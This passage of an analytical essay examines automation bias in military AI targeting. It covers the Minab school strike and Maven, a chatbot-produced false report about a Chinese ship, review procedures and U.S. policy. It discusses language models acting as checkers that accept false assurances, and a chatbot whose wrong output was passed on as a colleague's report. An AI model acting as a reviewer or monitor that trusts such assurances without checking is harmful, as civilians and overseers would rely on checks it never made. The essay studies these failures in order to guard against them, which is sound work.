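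The timing of the two missiles is less clear. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* includes reports that the strikes were about 40 minutes apart. Stewart and Ali's *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* quotes a munitions specialist who told Reuters that the school and the base next to it had suffered "multiple simultaneous or near-simultaneous strikes". If the gap was 40 minutes, someone may have had a chance to stop the second missile.

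Estimates of the death toll also differ. The most detailed count comes from Minab's prosecutor, whose April figures appear in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026).

| Who gave the figure | When | Total dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's UN ambassador in Geneva, in Stewart and Ali | March | Not given | 150 students |
| Iranian officials, in Fox News | March | 168–180 | Most of the dead |
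| News organisations, in The Week | March | At least 175 | Most of the dead |
| Minab's prosecutor, in DeCamp | April | 156 | 120 students |
| Bloomberg, in the Los Angeles Times | September | More than 150 | At least 123 |

The prosecutor listed 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and a teacher's unborn child. These add up to his total, which is lower than the March figures. That is some reason to trust it, since an official who wanted to exaggerate the toll would have had little reason to reduce it. But he is an Iranian official, and the American government has not confirmed any figure.

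### What the inquiries found about the school

By early March, a preliminary American inquiry had found that Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, made a targeting mistake using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Investigators did not yet fully understand how the data had reached Central Command or why nobody had verified it. Bloomberg later reported that the analyst's note about the site, which never reached the main target database, dated from 2019.

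Sputnik's *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), a Russian state outlet's summary of a CNN report, says that the Pentagon never authorised the last phase of the usual damage assessment, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency establishes what led to an incident. A separate command investigation, under a general from outside Central Command, went ahead. People who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation, which began in March, told Bloomberg that it had been nearly complete for months.

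Its report had apparently not been made public by early December 2026. The Straits Times reported in *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told some Pentagon staff in October that they intended to hold it back until after the November elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official said that the investigation was continuing. Bills in both houses of Congress would require the Pentagon to hand over the report.

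A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. In its view, the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and the failure "went beyond negligence". A White House spokeswoman responded by attacking the UN Human Rights Council's record and said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The mission's finding does not depend on what Maven did, because the duty to verify binds an attacker whether a person or a computer labeled the target.

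### Why Minab is not a proven AI error

The claim that AI contributed comes from the officials Bloomberg interviewed. They said some people at Central Command relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Bloomberg could not establish why they expected this.

That claim concerns people's reliance on software and does not establish that the software misidentified a building. The officials said that the site, which the database still listed as an IRGC facility, went into Maven along with other potential targets and "ultimately emerged" as a recommended target for the first day. The wrong label therefore existed before Maven processed it. The wording does not make clear whether Maven raised the site's priority or staff did so with Maven's help. In *Kako je 'veriga ubijanja' za vojaški cilj izbrala šolo*, the Slovenian news site 24ur also cautions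 that Bloomberg does not find that AI itself selected the school and ordered the strike. There is also no public evidence that Claude handled this site.

Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data. They also said that users often come to understand a tool differently from how the contract describes it. If so, Palantir could be right about its contract, and officers could still have relied on Maven to catch faulty intelligence when the contract did not require it to.

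If the officials are right, the mistake was an error of omission. Maven did not flag the school, and some staff took that as a sign that the record was sound. Skitka's students missed events in much the same way when their aid failed to announce them, but their aid was supposed to do so. At Minab, the software may not have had a function for giving the warning that people were waiting for. They needed to know which checks the software did not perform, and better calibration of Maven's scores would not have shown them that.

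It is hard to say whether the strike would have happened without AI. A staff working from paper lists would have read the same database entry, which had been wrong for years and which people had not corrected despite reviewing the building several times. But people who spend hours assembling a list by hand have more chances to open a recent photograph, and they have no reason to think that a computer has already checked for old data. By saving time and creating that mistaken expectation, AI could have made the old error more likely to go unnoticed.

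Human checks might have caught the error. Hegseth had cut several of the Pentagon's civilian-protection teams by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the school. Such a review was routine but not mandatory, and it is unclear from Bloomberg's account whether one would have raised doubts. It is also unclear whether Central Command used target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence. The Decoder reports that a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times it would be unthinkable to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

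Investigators found that the people involved remained highly confident that the site was an IRGC facility, according to The Free Press Journal. Reviewers who read the same entry could have become more confident because they agreed with one another. They would not have corrected their mistake by looking at the photographs either, since officials reportedly used seven-year-old images.

After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work says it has already caught some anomalies. The function is sensible, but it also gives staff a better reason to treat a record as sound because Maven has not flagged it, as some reportedly did before Minab. The risk of doing so depends on how many stale records the function misses, and Palantir has not published that figure.

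### A chatbot's report on a Chinese ship

Software did produce the false claim in a less deadly case from the same war. In September 2026 Lillis and Cohen, citing four people familiar with the episode, revealed that an AI-assisted intelligence report in the spring had wrongly stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The Indian Express summarises their article in detail.

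An analyst at US Special Operations Command entered classified intercepts, information about the ship's manifest (its cargo list) and other public material into a chatbot, which wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components. The underlying intelligence came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into an intelligence report, which went out across the military.

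The report caused alarm, and the military prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when more experienced analysts checked the underlying information. They found the mistake and learned that a chatbot had helped produce the report, and the operation stopped.

The table shows who could have known before then that AI was involved. The answers are the most likely ones based on CNN's account, since the report itself is not public.

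| Person | What they probably had | Could they have known about the AI? |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst | The manifest details, the intercepts and the chatbot's answer | Yes |
| Anyone who reviewed the report before release | The finished report, perhaps some sources | Only if the analyst told them or they asked |
| Staff who planned the interception | The finished report | Probably not |
| Aircrews and the boarding party | Orders that relied on the report | Almost certainly not |
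| The analysts who made the late check | The report and the information behind it | Yes, once they traced the claim back |

Only the analyst clearly over-trusted a chatbot. The planners trusted what looked like a colleague's work, much as the air-warfare adviser on the Vincennes trusted reports from people he knew. Training them to be sceptical of AI would have made little difference, because they had no reason to think they were reading AI output. A habit of asking for the source behind a serious claim would have worked whether a person or a chatbot had written it.

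Checking was possible because the manifest still existed and someone qualified could read it. The ship was also a slow target, so a delay of an hour or two would probably have mattered little. An officer who receives a false report about a vehicle about to drive away may have the same question but no time to get an answer.

The public does not know what prompted the late check. If the military always verifies intelligence before it boards a foreign ship, then a safeguard worked, although later than it should have. If one experienced analyst happened to find the claim odd, the outcome depended on who was on duty. The public also does not know which chatbot the original analyst used, what the manifest listed, or how many people approved the report.

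One source said the report "almost started a war", but a boarding party that found ordinary cargo might have caused only a diplomatic crisis. The basic story is better supported, since it comes from four people and nobody has publicly contradicted it. Neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific command answered CNN's questions. One source added that similar false outputs had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence community, but gave no number.

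### What war reports reveal, and why they give no rate

These cases include conditions that researchers left out of their experiments. No participant had a commander who accepted a known share of wrong targets, as Lavender's users reportedly did. None received an AI's claim as an ordinary report from a colleague, or had to notice that a database entry was years out of date. Reports from war can show that such situations occur and which steps in the chain a mistake passed through. After reading about Minab, an experimenter might test whether officers overestimate what their software checks, which nobody had much reason to study before.

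These reports cannot show how often people over-trust AI. Calculating a catch rate, the share of wrong nominations that reviewers stop, requires knowing how many they stopped as well as how many they approved. Suppose, for the sake of the arithmetic, that the school was the only wrong target among the thousand that American forces struck on the first day. The reviewers' catch rate would be 0 per cent if they had rejected no other wrong nominations, 90 per cent if they had rejected nine, and 99 per cent if they had rejected 99, but the news would have been the same in each case.

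The number of wrong approvals is also uncertain. The Minab strike became widely known because it killed more than a hundred children in a building that had a website. If a missile had destroyed an empty warehouse that the database listed as a barracks, reporters might never have heard of it, and the military might have counted the strike as a success.

Journalists are also more likely to hear from an officer troubled by 20-second approvals, who has a reason to call a reporter, than from one who spent an hour on a file and rejected it. The reports therefore probably make automatic approval look more common than it was, though secrecy has the opposite effect by hiding cases that nobody leaks.

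Command approval of Lavender's list partly explains why the Israeli experiments and the accounts from Gaza seem to contradict each other. Shereshevsky's participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from an AI, and he warns that claims of automation bias in targeting often lack evidence. But he and his colleagues asked people for their own judgment about a strike, while +972's sources described officers whose command had already approved the list, so the same officer could distrust Lavender in a survey and still approve its names in 20 seconds on duty.

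## Ways to question an output in the time available

An officer whose orders allow them to question a target nomination still has to decide whether doing so is worth the time. Questioning it can expose an error before anyone dies, but it also delays the strike and sometimes leads the officer to reject a sound nomination.

### When asking is worth the delay

Let p be the chance that the output is wrong, c the chance that questioning exposes the error, and L the loss from acting on a wrong output. Let D be the loss from delay, f the chance that questioning leads the officer to reject a valid target, and M the value of that target. An officer who acts at once expects to lose pL. An officer who asks first expects to lose p(1 − c)L from the errors that slip through, plus D, plus (1 − p)fM from valid targets wrongly rejected. Asking is therefore better when:

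pcL > D + (1 − p)fM

Suppose p is 0.1, c is 0.5, L is 100, f is 0.05 and M is 20. The left side is 5 and the loss from wrongly rejected targets is 0.9, so the officer should ask whether the loss from the delay is less than 4.1. The units are arbitrary because only the ratios matter.

For a fixed building, waiting a few hours might do 1 unit of harm. Even a poor check is then worth making if it exposes about one error in five. Rereading the same faulty record exposes no errors (c = 0), so it is never worth doing.

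For an incoming missile, by contrast, if a hit would mean a loss of 60 and the delay would let half of the real missiles through, D is 0.9 × 0.5 × 60, or 27. That is far more than the question could save, so the crew should fire. But with the same losses, the crew should wait if more than about 40 per cent of such alarms come from friendly aircraft or faults, which could happen in a war where the enemy has few missiles and many allied jets are flying.

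Officers rarely know p or c, and the formula leaves out how checking one case affects others. Finding one stale record may lead staff to correct fifty others, but spending ten minutes on one file leaves less time for the next.

Commanders have a legal duty to verify a target, so they must still make any feasible check, whatever the result of the formula. The formula also assumes that a correct output leads to a good strike. A 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks explains that in British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser advises on whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser on whether to carry it out. It gives the example of an enemy commander who has been correctly identified but is in secret ceasefire talks that his death would end.

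### What experienced naval officers do

An officer won't work out a formula while an aircraft is closing on the ship. *Critical Thinking Skills in Tactical Decision Making* (Cohen, Freeman and Thompson, 1998) describes a rough equivalent called the quick test. Cohen, Freeman and Thompson studied interviews with US Navy officers about nine real incidents in which the officers had to decide whether to engage a contact of unknown intent. They concluded that an officer should probably act immediately unless the risk of delay is acceptable, a mistake would be serious, and the situation is unfamiliar or does not quite fit. These conditions correspond roughly to D, L and p.

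Experienced officers also found ways to make waiting less risky. Junior officers tended to stop thinking once the ship was inside the manual's range for the enemy's weapon. Senior officers asked at what range this enemy had actually fired in the past, and what a pilot would have to do before firing, such as change altitude. They prepared their weapons and chose a tripwire, an event that would make them fire, so they could keep thinking for longer without being slower to respond.

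Cohen and colleagues taught officers to question a conclusion using a method called the crystal ball. The officer imagines that an infallible source says the conclusion is wrong even though all the observations are true, and has to explain how that could be. The officer then imagines that the source rejects this explanation, and has to find another.

In one incident, a slow, low aircraft approached an American cruiser from the direction of Iran without answering identification queries. Everything except its low speed fit an attack. An officer on the cruiser tried to explain why a hostile aircraft would fly so slowly. A pilot searching by eye would not fly straight, one with good intelligence would head directly for the ship, and one searching by radar would give off signals. That left a pilot who meant to fire blind, which seemed unlikely. The officer held fire and pointed a fire-control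 radar at the aircraft as a warning, and its crew immediately switched on a friendly identification code.

The researchers tested the training twice, on computer simulations that they paused three times to ask officers about a contact's intent.

| | Newport, 60 officers | Monterey, 35 officers |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 40 trained for 90 minutes, 20 controls | Two two-hour training sessions, no controls |
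| Conflicting evidence listed at each pause | 1.4 trained, 0.9 controls | 1.6 before, 2.6 after |
| Alternative readings of intent at each pause | 3.6 trained, 3.3 controls (not significant) | 2.7 before, 3.8 after |
| Agreement with an expert, one scenario | 77% trained, 43% controls | 60% before, 81% after |
| Agreement with an expert, other scenario | No change | No change |

These are encouraging results for a few hours of teaching, but accuracy improved in only one of the two scenarios each time. Practice may explain part of the gain at Monterey, which had no control group. Officers were also told to list conflicting evidence, so the results measure how well they could do it when asked, and officers may still not think to do it at the end of a night shift.

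The training at Newport might also have raised scores simply by making officers slower to see an attack. That would have helped in the scenario where trained officers did better, because the contact claimed to be on a rescue mission and the expert favoured offering help. Controls more often called contacts hostile. If the right answer in the other scenario was "hostile", the lack of any change there would count against this explanation.

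An Army trial gives some reason to think that critical-thinking training taught officers more than caution. *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment* (Cohen, Freeman and colleagues, 1996) reports results for 29 trained officers and eight controls, who rated an assessment of the enemy's plans before and after reading new information. The trained officers were less inclined to drop an assessment too early on some problems and less inclined to cling to one on others, and a general shift towards doubt would not produce both effects. But their arguments were not significantly more numerous or better overall, although fewer were beside the point. Eight controls are also too few for much confidence in the results.

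None of these trials involved AI, and the quick test fits AI badly in one respect. Officers are meant to think harder when something looks unfamiliar, but a wrong nomination from software can look ordinary. The school at Minab, for example, reached the staff as one more entry for a military site. For AI outputs, it would be better to ask when someone last checked outputs of this kind against the truth than to ask whether this one looks odd.

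### Deciding before seeing the answer

Civilian researchers have tested several changes to what people see on the screen and when they see it. One group of methods, called cognitive forcing, makes it harder to accept an answer quickly. The system may hide its answer until the person has given their own, show it only on request, or ask the person why it might be wrong. *AI Watchdog* (2026), which summarises this research, reports that forcing reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do for single decisions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, also lists forcing and second opinions among the methods that helped.

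This support is weaker than it appears. The review cites a single experiment for its conclusion about forcing, and 20 of its 22 studies used people with no expertise in the task. *AI Watchdog* also describes how three forcing methods failed to reduce bias among 373 people who judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The methods were least effective for people who dislike effortful thinking. That task resembles scoring suspected fighters more closely than most laboratory tasks do, since both involve using indirect signs to predict whether someone is dangerous.

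People also dislike being slowed down. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that, in earlier research, the methods that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones users found frustrating or cumbersome. An officer with forty files waiting may get around such a check by typing "no concerns" in the box for reasons.

Forcing can also appear to work when it only makes people reject more outputs, right or wrong. *From Text to Trust* (2025) measures over-reliance as the share of wrong outputs that people follow, and under-reliance as the share of right outputs that they reject. Suppose that, among 100 nominations with ten wrong, forcing cuts over-reliance from 60 to 40 per cent and raises under-reliance from 5 to 15 per cent. The reviewer stops two more wrong nominations but rejects nine more sound ones. The measure of judgment introduced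 earlier, d′, falls slightly, from about 1.4 to 1.3. A command might still accept that trade to protect civilians, but the gain would come from more caution rather than better questioning. Researchers who report only over-reliance cannot tell which of the two caused an improvement.

Kahn and colleagues had their cadets identify each aircraft before seeing any advice, which is easy when everyone looks at every aircraft. This is harder in targeting because the software has usually chosen which buildings the officer sees. Even with the label hidden, the officer knows that the software flagged something about the building. A command could avoid this by mixing in buildings that the software did not flag. If half of the images showed unflagged buildings, analysts would have twice as many to look at, so the method suits a morning's planning better than an urgent strike.

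### Explanations, uncertainty and effort

Explanations have often failed to reduce over-reliance on AI. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 participants in which they helped only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. Raees and Papangelis found no effect from explanations that show similar examples or the features behind an output. *From Text to Trust* tested adding an analysis written by a language model to the AI's recommendation, either all at once or step by step. Neither version significantly changed accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance.

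The result about effort suggests that a targeting screen should make its outputs easy to check. An operator needs more time to test a paragraph on why a building is probably a command post than to believe it. With a link that opens the original photograph and shows its date in large type, checking takes less work than starting from nothing.

The review cites only one experiment on displaying the AI's uncertainty, and the display had no effect. That is too little evidence to dismiss the idea. A display may well help if the scores are calibrated, but an uncalibrated "90 per cent" gives an officer another reason to stop checking the output.

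The effort needed to reject an output also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. This supports Talbert's worry about a screen where approval takes one click and a challenge takes five. Making both take the same number of clicks is probably the easiest remedy.

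There is less evidence on whether extra time helps. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted pathology, about 7 per cent of judgments showed automation bias in its purest form. Time pressure did not make these errors more frequent, but it seemed to make them more severe, because participants moved closer to the wrong output. With so few errors, the experiment could easily have missed an effect on frequency.

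### Planted errors and training about AI

A command can add target nominations that it knows to be wrong and see who stops them. Airports do something similar when they project images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. Reviewers who hardly ever see a real error can get into the habit of answering that there is none, and planted errors should help against this by making errors more common. The command can also measure what share of the planted errors reviewers catch.

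Suppose a reviewer sees 100 nominations a day, one of them wrong, and the command plants five more wrong ones. About 6 per cent of the files now contain an error instead of 1 per cent. After 20 days the reviewer has seen 100 planted errors. If they stopped 60, their catch rate on such errors is about 60 per cent, with a margin of roughly ten points either way. Without planted errors, gathering that much evidence would take 100 days, and only if someone later discovered that each wrong nomination was wrong.

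A false target must never reach a weapon, so the safest place for planted errors is a training feed that looks like the live one but has no connection to the firing units. The planted errors must also resemble the errors that matter, because reviewers who learn to spot crude fakes, such as a barracks in the middle of a lake, may be no better at noticing a target based on a ten-year-old record. The command also has to count how many sound nominations each reviewer rejects. Otherwise, the test will reward people who reject everything.

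Several writers recommend training people about AI. Schneider, in *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea*, wants users to learn to question AI, because inexperienced users may trust everything it produces or nothing. In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (2026), Ringquist and Thompson, both instructors at a US Army staff school, draw on Aristotle's view that people acquire judgment through practice. On that view, officers who repeatedly defer to software would lose their judgment, even if the software were right each time. Routinely ignoring tools that improve decisions would also show poor judgment.

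These points rest on argument rather than measurement. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI over-trusted it most, which is a reason to test any short course before giving it to a whole army. The naval training looks like a better starting point, since it taught officers how to examine a conclusion critically rather than how the equipment worked. Cohen and colleagues mention a version for helicopter crews that covered how to monitor a decision aid's reliability and adjust their use of it to the stakes and the time available, but they give no results.

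### A second AI as challenger

Software could also do some of the questioning. The War on the Rocks commentary proposes an AI that acts as a live "red team", continuously testing targeting recommendations against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. It could read every file without getting tired.

Suppose it objects to 80 per cent of wrong nominations and 20 per cent of sound ones. Out of 100 nominations with ten wrong, it would raise 26 objections, eight of them justified. At ten minutes each, officers could examine those 26 files in under four and a half hours, compared with nearly 17 hours for all 100. The other 74 would still include two wrong nominations, and the danger is that officers may take the lack of an objection as clearance, much as some staff reportedly did with Maven before the strike on Minab.

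The 80 per cent is also too high if the challenger uses the same database as the first system, because it would miss out-of-date entries for the same reason a second officer would. Buying the second model from a different company would not fix this.

Agreement between sources misled a human commander in much the same way. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), a former US Army Ranger platoon leader recalls a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. The snipers and gunners may have been interpreting the same movement in light of the same intercepts. Ramos thinks an AI system that combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. It could have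 done so only if one of its feeds had included contradicting information, such as the position of the friendly troops.

A challenger may also believe another tool's output. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested this on language models that looked for security flaws in computer code. Each model received a function and notes from an analysis program. Some notes were false assurances that a missing safety check existed, and others were false alarms that an existing check was missing. The models could have tested either kind by reading the code. False assurances lowered their detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, while false alarms never significantly lowered their accuracy. The models tended to look for the check and find it after an alarm, but they tended to accept an assurance without looking.

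The equivalent in a targeting file is a line such as "no civilians detected" or "record verified". If a challenger treats that line as the code-reading models treated their notes, the challenger will be weakest where a check would protect the most people. Reading code differs from assessing targets, and other models may behave differently, but Liu and Gao found the same asymmetry when they repeated the test on seven new models.

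One attempted fix, telling the models to treat assurances as unproven, worked well at first but failed on new data. Another checked each note against the code in a separate step, then showed the model which notes had failed. This raised accuracy under false assurances by 12 points for one model, but the gain for another was half as large and not statistically significant. A targeting staff could borrow this method by giving the challenger one claim and its source at a time. Asking "Does this intercept name a military unit?" is more promising than asking "Is this report sound?"

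### Six questions and three time budgets

The evidence favours a short procedure for checking the original evidence, rather than general suspicion. No one has tested the procedure below as a whole. In practice, the last question comes first because its answer determines which column applies.

| Question | Seconds | Minutes | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the claim come from? | Settle beforehand | Open the original image or intercept, not the summary | Trace every claim to a sensor or a person |
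| How old is it? | Settle beforehand | Read the dates on the image and the database entry | Get a new image and correct the record |
| What independent source agrees? | Glance at one raw reading | Call a patrol or another headquarters | Give another team the evidence without the label |
| What else would explain it? | Compare with warning signs agreed beforehand | Name two innocent explanations and look for a sign of each | Repeat the crystal ball until the answers run out |
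| Who is there now? | Look at the live picture | Watch the entrances | Observe through a normal day and search public maps |
| What does waiting cost? | Follow a limit set beforehand | Work out when the chance passes, and how to extend it | Usually little |

A checklist can introduce errors. In an early trial, Liu and Gao gave a model the analysis program's facts as a list of points to clear. The model judged only five or six of 30 pairs of functions correctly, compared with ten when it had no facts, because it declared more functions safe after working through the list. People may react the same way to a completed checklist. The form should therefore ask for what the officer found, such as the date on the photograph, because an officer can tick a box marked "date checked" without opening the photograph.

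### The building with two masts

In the invented example of the building with two masts, the file still contains the label "probable command post" and the language model's claim that the 14th Brigade has its headquarters there. The model based that claim on a patrol report and an intercepted call.

An analyst with a day to spare opens the intercept, finds that "14th" was a date and removes the brigade from the file. The analyst then shows a colleague the photographs without the label and asks what the building is. The colleague suggests a telephone exchange or a clinic with a radio for its ambulances. To test these suggestions, the analyst asks for images from the morning, when a clinic would have patients, and from the night, when a headquarters would have guards. The analyst also searches public maps for a clinic that may be missing from the military database.

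Now suppose that a new intercept suggests an enemy general will leave the building in twenty minutes. Delay does almost no harm until he leaves, when the chance to strike him there is lost. The officer therefore has time for a check that takes eight minutes but not one that takes thirty, and picks the checks that fit. Opening both intercepts takes two minutes, and reading the dates on the image and the database entry takes one. Meanwhile, a colleague calls the patrol, and a drone operator watches the ground-floor entrance. If people are carrying a stretcher inside, the officer has learned what matters most and can stop checking.

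If the question is still open when the twenty minutes run out, the officer has to choose between striking and letting the general go. With the earlier values of 100 for a wrong strike and 20 for a valid target, letting him go is the better choice once the chance of error exceeds about 17 per cent. The law can forbid the strike at a much lower chance of error. If the drone can follow the general's car, the officer may also be able to gain time, as the officers discussed earlier did, and still have a chance to strike after he leaves.

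In the last version, someone on the roof starts firing rockets at a patrol in the open. The officer has perhaps thirty seconds. The live picture shows the roof but not the ground floor, and there is no time to open a file. Everything else the officer needs to know must already be on the screen or in their head:

- when a person last confirmed what the building contains, and whether there is a clinic, school or shelter in it or next to it;
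- how often the detector has been wrong in this terrain and season;
- which checks the software does not make, such as whether the record is out of date;
- what the officer may do without asking anyone, and what would count as a reason to hold fire;
- whether the radio link to the patrol works.

The officer can still use the thirty seconds to ask whether the patrol can take cover. If it can, waiting becomes less dangerous, and the officer can use the checks listed for when minutes are available.

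Staff can do this preparation for the buildings around a planned patrol route, but not for a whole city. Where they have not done it, a human approval given in seconds adds little to the software's output. The command should decide beforehand whether it is willing to fire on that basis.

### What the officer needs from the command

At ten minutes per nomination, a reviewer who can concentrate for six hours a day can handle 36. Three reviewers can handle 108, so a command with three should stop accepting nominations for the day at about that number, even if the software can produce more. Without a cap, reviewers have less time for each nomination as the queue grows. A command also needs enough reviewers. Central Command's civilian-protection team was reduced to one person, who would need about 28 days at this pace to review a thousand targets.

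The officer must also be able to stop a strike without suffering for it. Johnson (2026), in *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?*, proposes mandatory override mechanisms, context-specific training and systems for calibrating trust. An override button is necessary, but an officer who has to explain each halt to an impatient general will learn not to press it. It would be fairer to require the same short written reason for approving a strike as for halting one, because questioning only the halts pressures officers to approve.

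The command should still review the results when officers are protected from punishment. Some halts will be wrong, and a valid target that escapes may go on to kill people. Where this can be known, the command needs to tell officers afterwards which of their halts and approvals were right or wrong. Otherwise f remains a guess, and officers cannot learn whether they are questioning outputs well or just often.

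Every summary should also keep its links to the documents behind it, so that people who receive it later can find the source, as the analysts who stopped the boarding of the Chinese ship could.

### An enemy who does not pause

Many officers will object that all this takes time, and that an enemy who skips it will strike first and win. The War on the Rocks commentary accepts that this objection is not necessarily wrong, and adds that questioning an AI's reasoning can use up the time the system saves.

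The objection is strongest when both sides are racing to fire first. In air defence, or in a duel between two gun batteries, a ten-second delay may decide who survives, and no last-moment procedure can remove that disadvantage. The checks have to come earlier, in tests of the equipment and in rules about when to leave it in automatic mode. Some errors will still get through that a slower process would have caught.

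This argument is much weaker for deliberate targets, because delaying each strike need not reduce the number of strikes in a day. If a review takes ten minutes and there are enough reviewers, each strike happens ten minutes later but the army carries out just as many. Reviewing a thousand nominations a day would take about 28 people at the pace described above, which is a real demand on staff but a small one for a force able to strike a thousand targets. A ten-minute review also would not use up the hours that software saved the staff who planned the strikes on Iran.

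The commentary replies that restraint holds alliances together and sustains support for a war at home, so careless strikes damage both in ways that speed cannot repair. That is plausible for a long war fought by a coalition. It would be less persuasive to a country under invasion, which may reasonably fear defeat more than criticism.

Pausing to check also makes purely military sense, because an enemy who knows that the other side fires on every high score can build decoys such as wooden launchers. If a decoy costs $10,000 and the missile that destroys it costs $1 million, the enemy gains each time someone approves a strike on one without checking. It gains more if it can put the decoy next to a hospital and film the strike.

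## Rules on human judgment, and whether compliance can be checked

To question an AI output properly, an officer needs time, access to the evidence behind it, and the authority to stop the strike. Official rules on military AI call for human judgment, but they rarely guarantee these conditions, and outsiders have few ways to check whether officers had them.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023). It requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon could meet this requirement by giving its operator the source images and a way to hold fire, even if the operator never opened an image. People who authorise or operate such weapons have a separate duty to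 do so "with appropriate care" and within the law of war and their rules of engagement.

Neither use of "appropriate" comes with a minimum. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for carrying the first phrase over from the 2012 directive without clarifying it. Loose wording has a practical justification, since a crew under missile attack cannot deliberate as long as a staff studying a bunker. The Pentagon could still allow for that difference by requiring each command to set a written minimum review time for each type of strike, but the directive contains no such requirement.

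It is more exact about equipment. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface easily, see the system's status, and switch functions on and off by clear procedures. The relevant staff must be able to audit the data sources. Developers must test the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, and monitor whether a change in the design or the surroundings calls for more tests. This monitoring requirement is relevant to the problem Maven had when its models were used in the snow of Ukraine after Afghanistan. But an operator who can see on a status display that a detector is running may still not know how often it is wrong in snow.

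### Whether the directive covers decision-support systems

The directive excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Maven recommends targets but does not fire at them, so the directive appears not to cover it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems* that this leaves a serious gap. The directive covers a guided missile that can select a vehicle as its target on its own, but apparently not software that picks out the same vehicle on a headquarters screen, even though the software could use the same algorithm and make the same mistake. The two researchers think officials have paid little attention to such software because they presume it preserves human judgment, when it actually shapes the decision before a person sees it.

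Defenders of the current arrangement can reply that other rules already apply. The law of war binds a commander whatever software the staff used. The Pentagon's AI ethical principles, adopted in 2020, cover all of its AI capabilities and require testing within each system's defined uses. *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, describes a revision of targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026. The revised doctrine also makes commanders responsible for priorities, effects and timing regardless of any automated tool, and instructs the military to "exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight".

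That reply settles who is responsible, but the officer at the screen cannot learn from a general instruction to avoid over-reliance how long to look, what to open or how often the system is wrong. The drafters called for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but did not supply them. Outsiders cannot examine the wording either, because the newest public version of the doctrine dates from 2018.

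Rosen and Anderson-Samways would amend the directive to require a named person accountable for each engagement in which AI generated the target or recommended force, careful human review of every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle, logs that people can read, and a legal review of the software itself. If each of five stages needed ten minutes per target, reviewing a thousand targets would take about 833 hours, or a day's work for 139 reviewers who can each concentrate for six hours. Yet five reviews of the same database entry would catch few more errors than one review.

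CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes a broader change, treating the software that combines sensor feeds and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. The directive's rules on testing and interfaces would then apply to Maven. Maven might still be exempt from the strictest safeguard, approval by three senior officials before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from that review, and Maven could count as semi-autonomous because a person still chooses each target.

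An amended directive would still bind only the Pentagon. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic points out that the 2023 version does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

### Rules that reward speed

The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy pushes the armed forces to adopt AI quickly. Oliverio (2026) describes it as "AI-first" in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. On 5 June, the White House issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and replaces the previous administration's memorandum on the same subject.

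NSPM-11 requires agencies to test their AI systems and make them reliable and controllable, which includes being able to monitor outcomes and correct problems. It gave defence and intelligence leaders 120 days to set up training on what AI can and cannot do. But the paragraph headed "Accountability" makes commanders answerable for obligations concerning censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and the civil liberties of Americans. It does not mention civilians in a war zone, who appear only in the introduction, as people whom precise operations can spare.

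The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered a review every year after that. Any reading of the 2023 wording may therefore soon be out of date.

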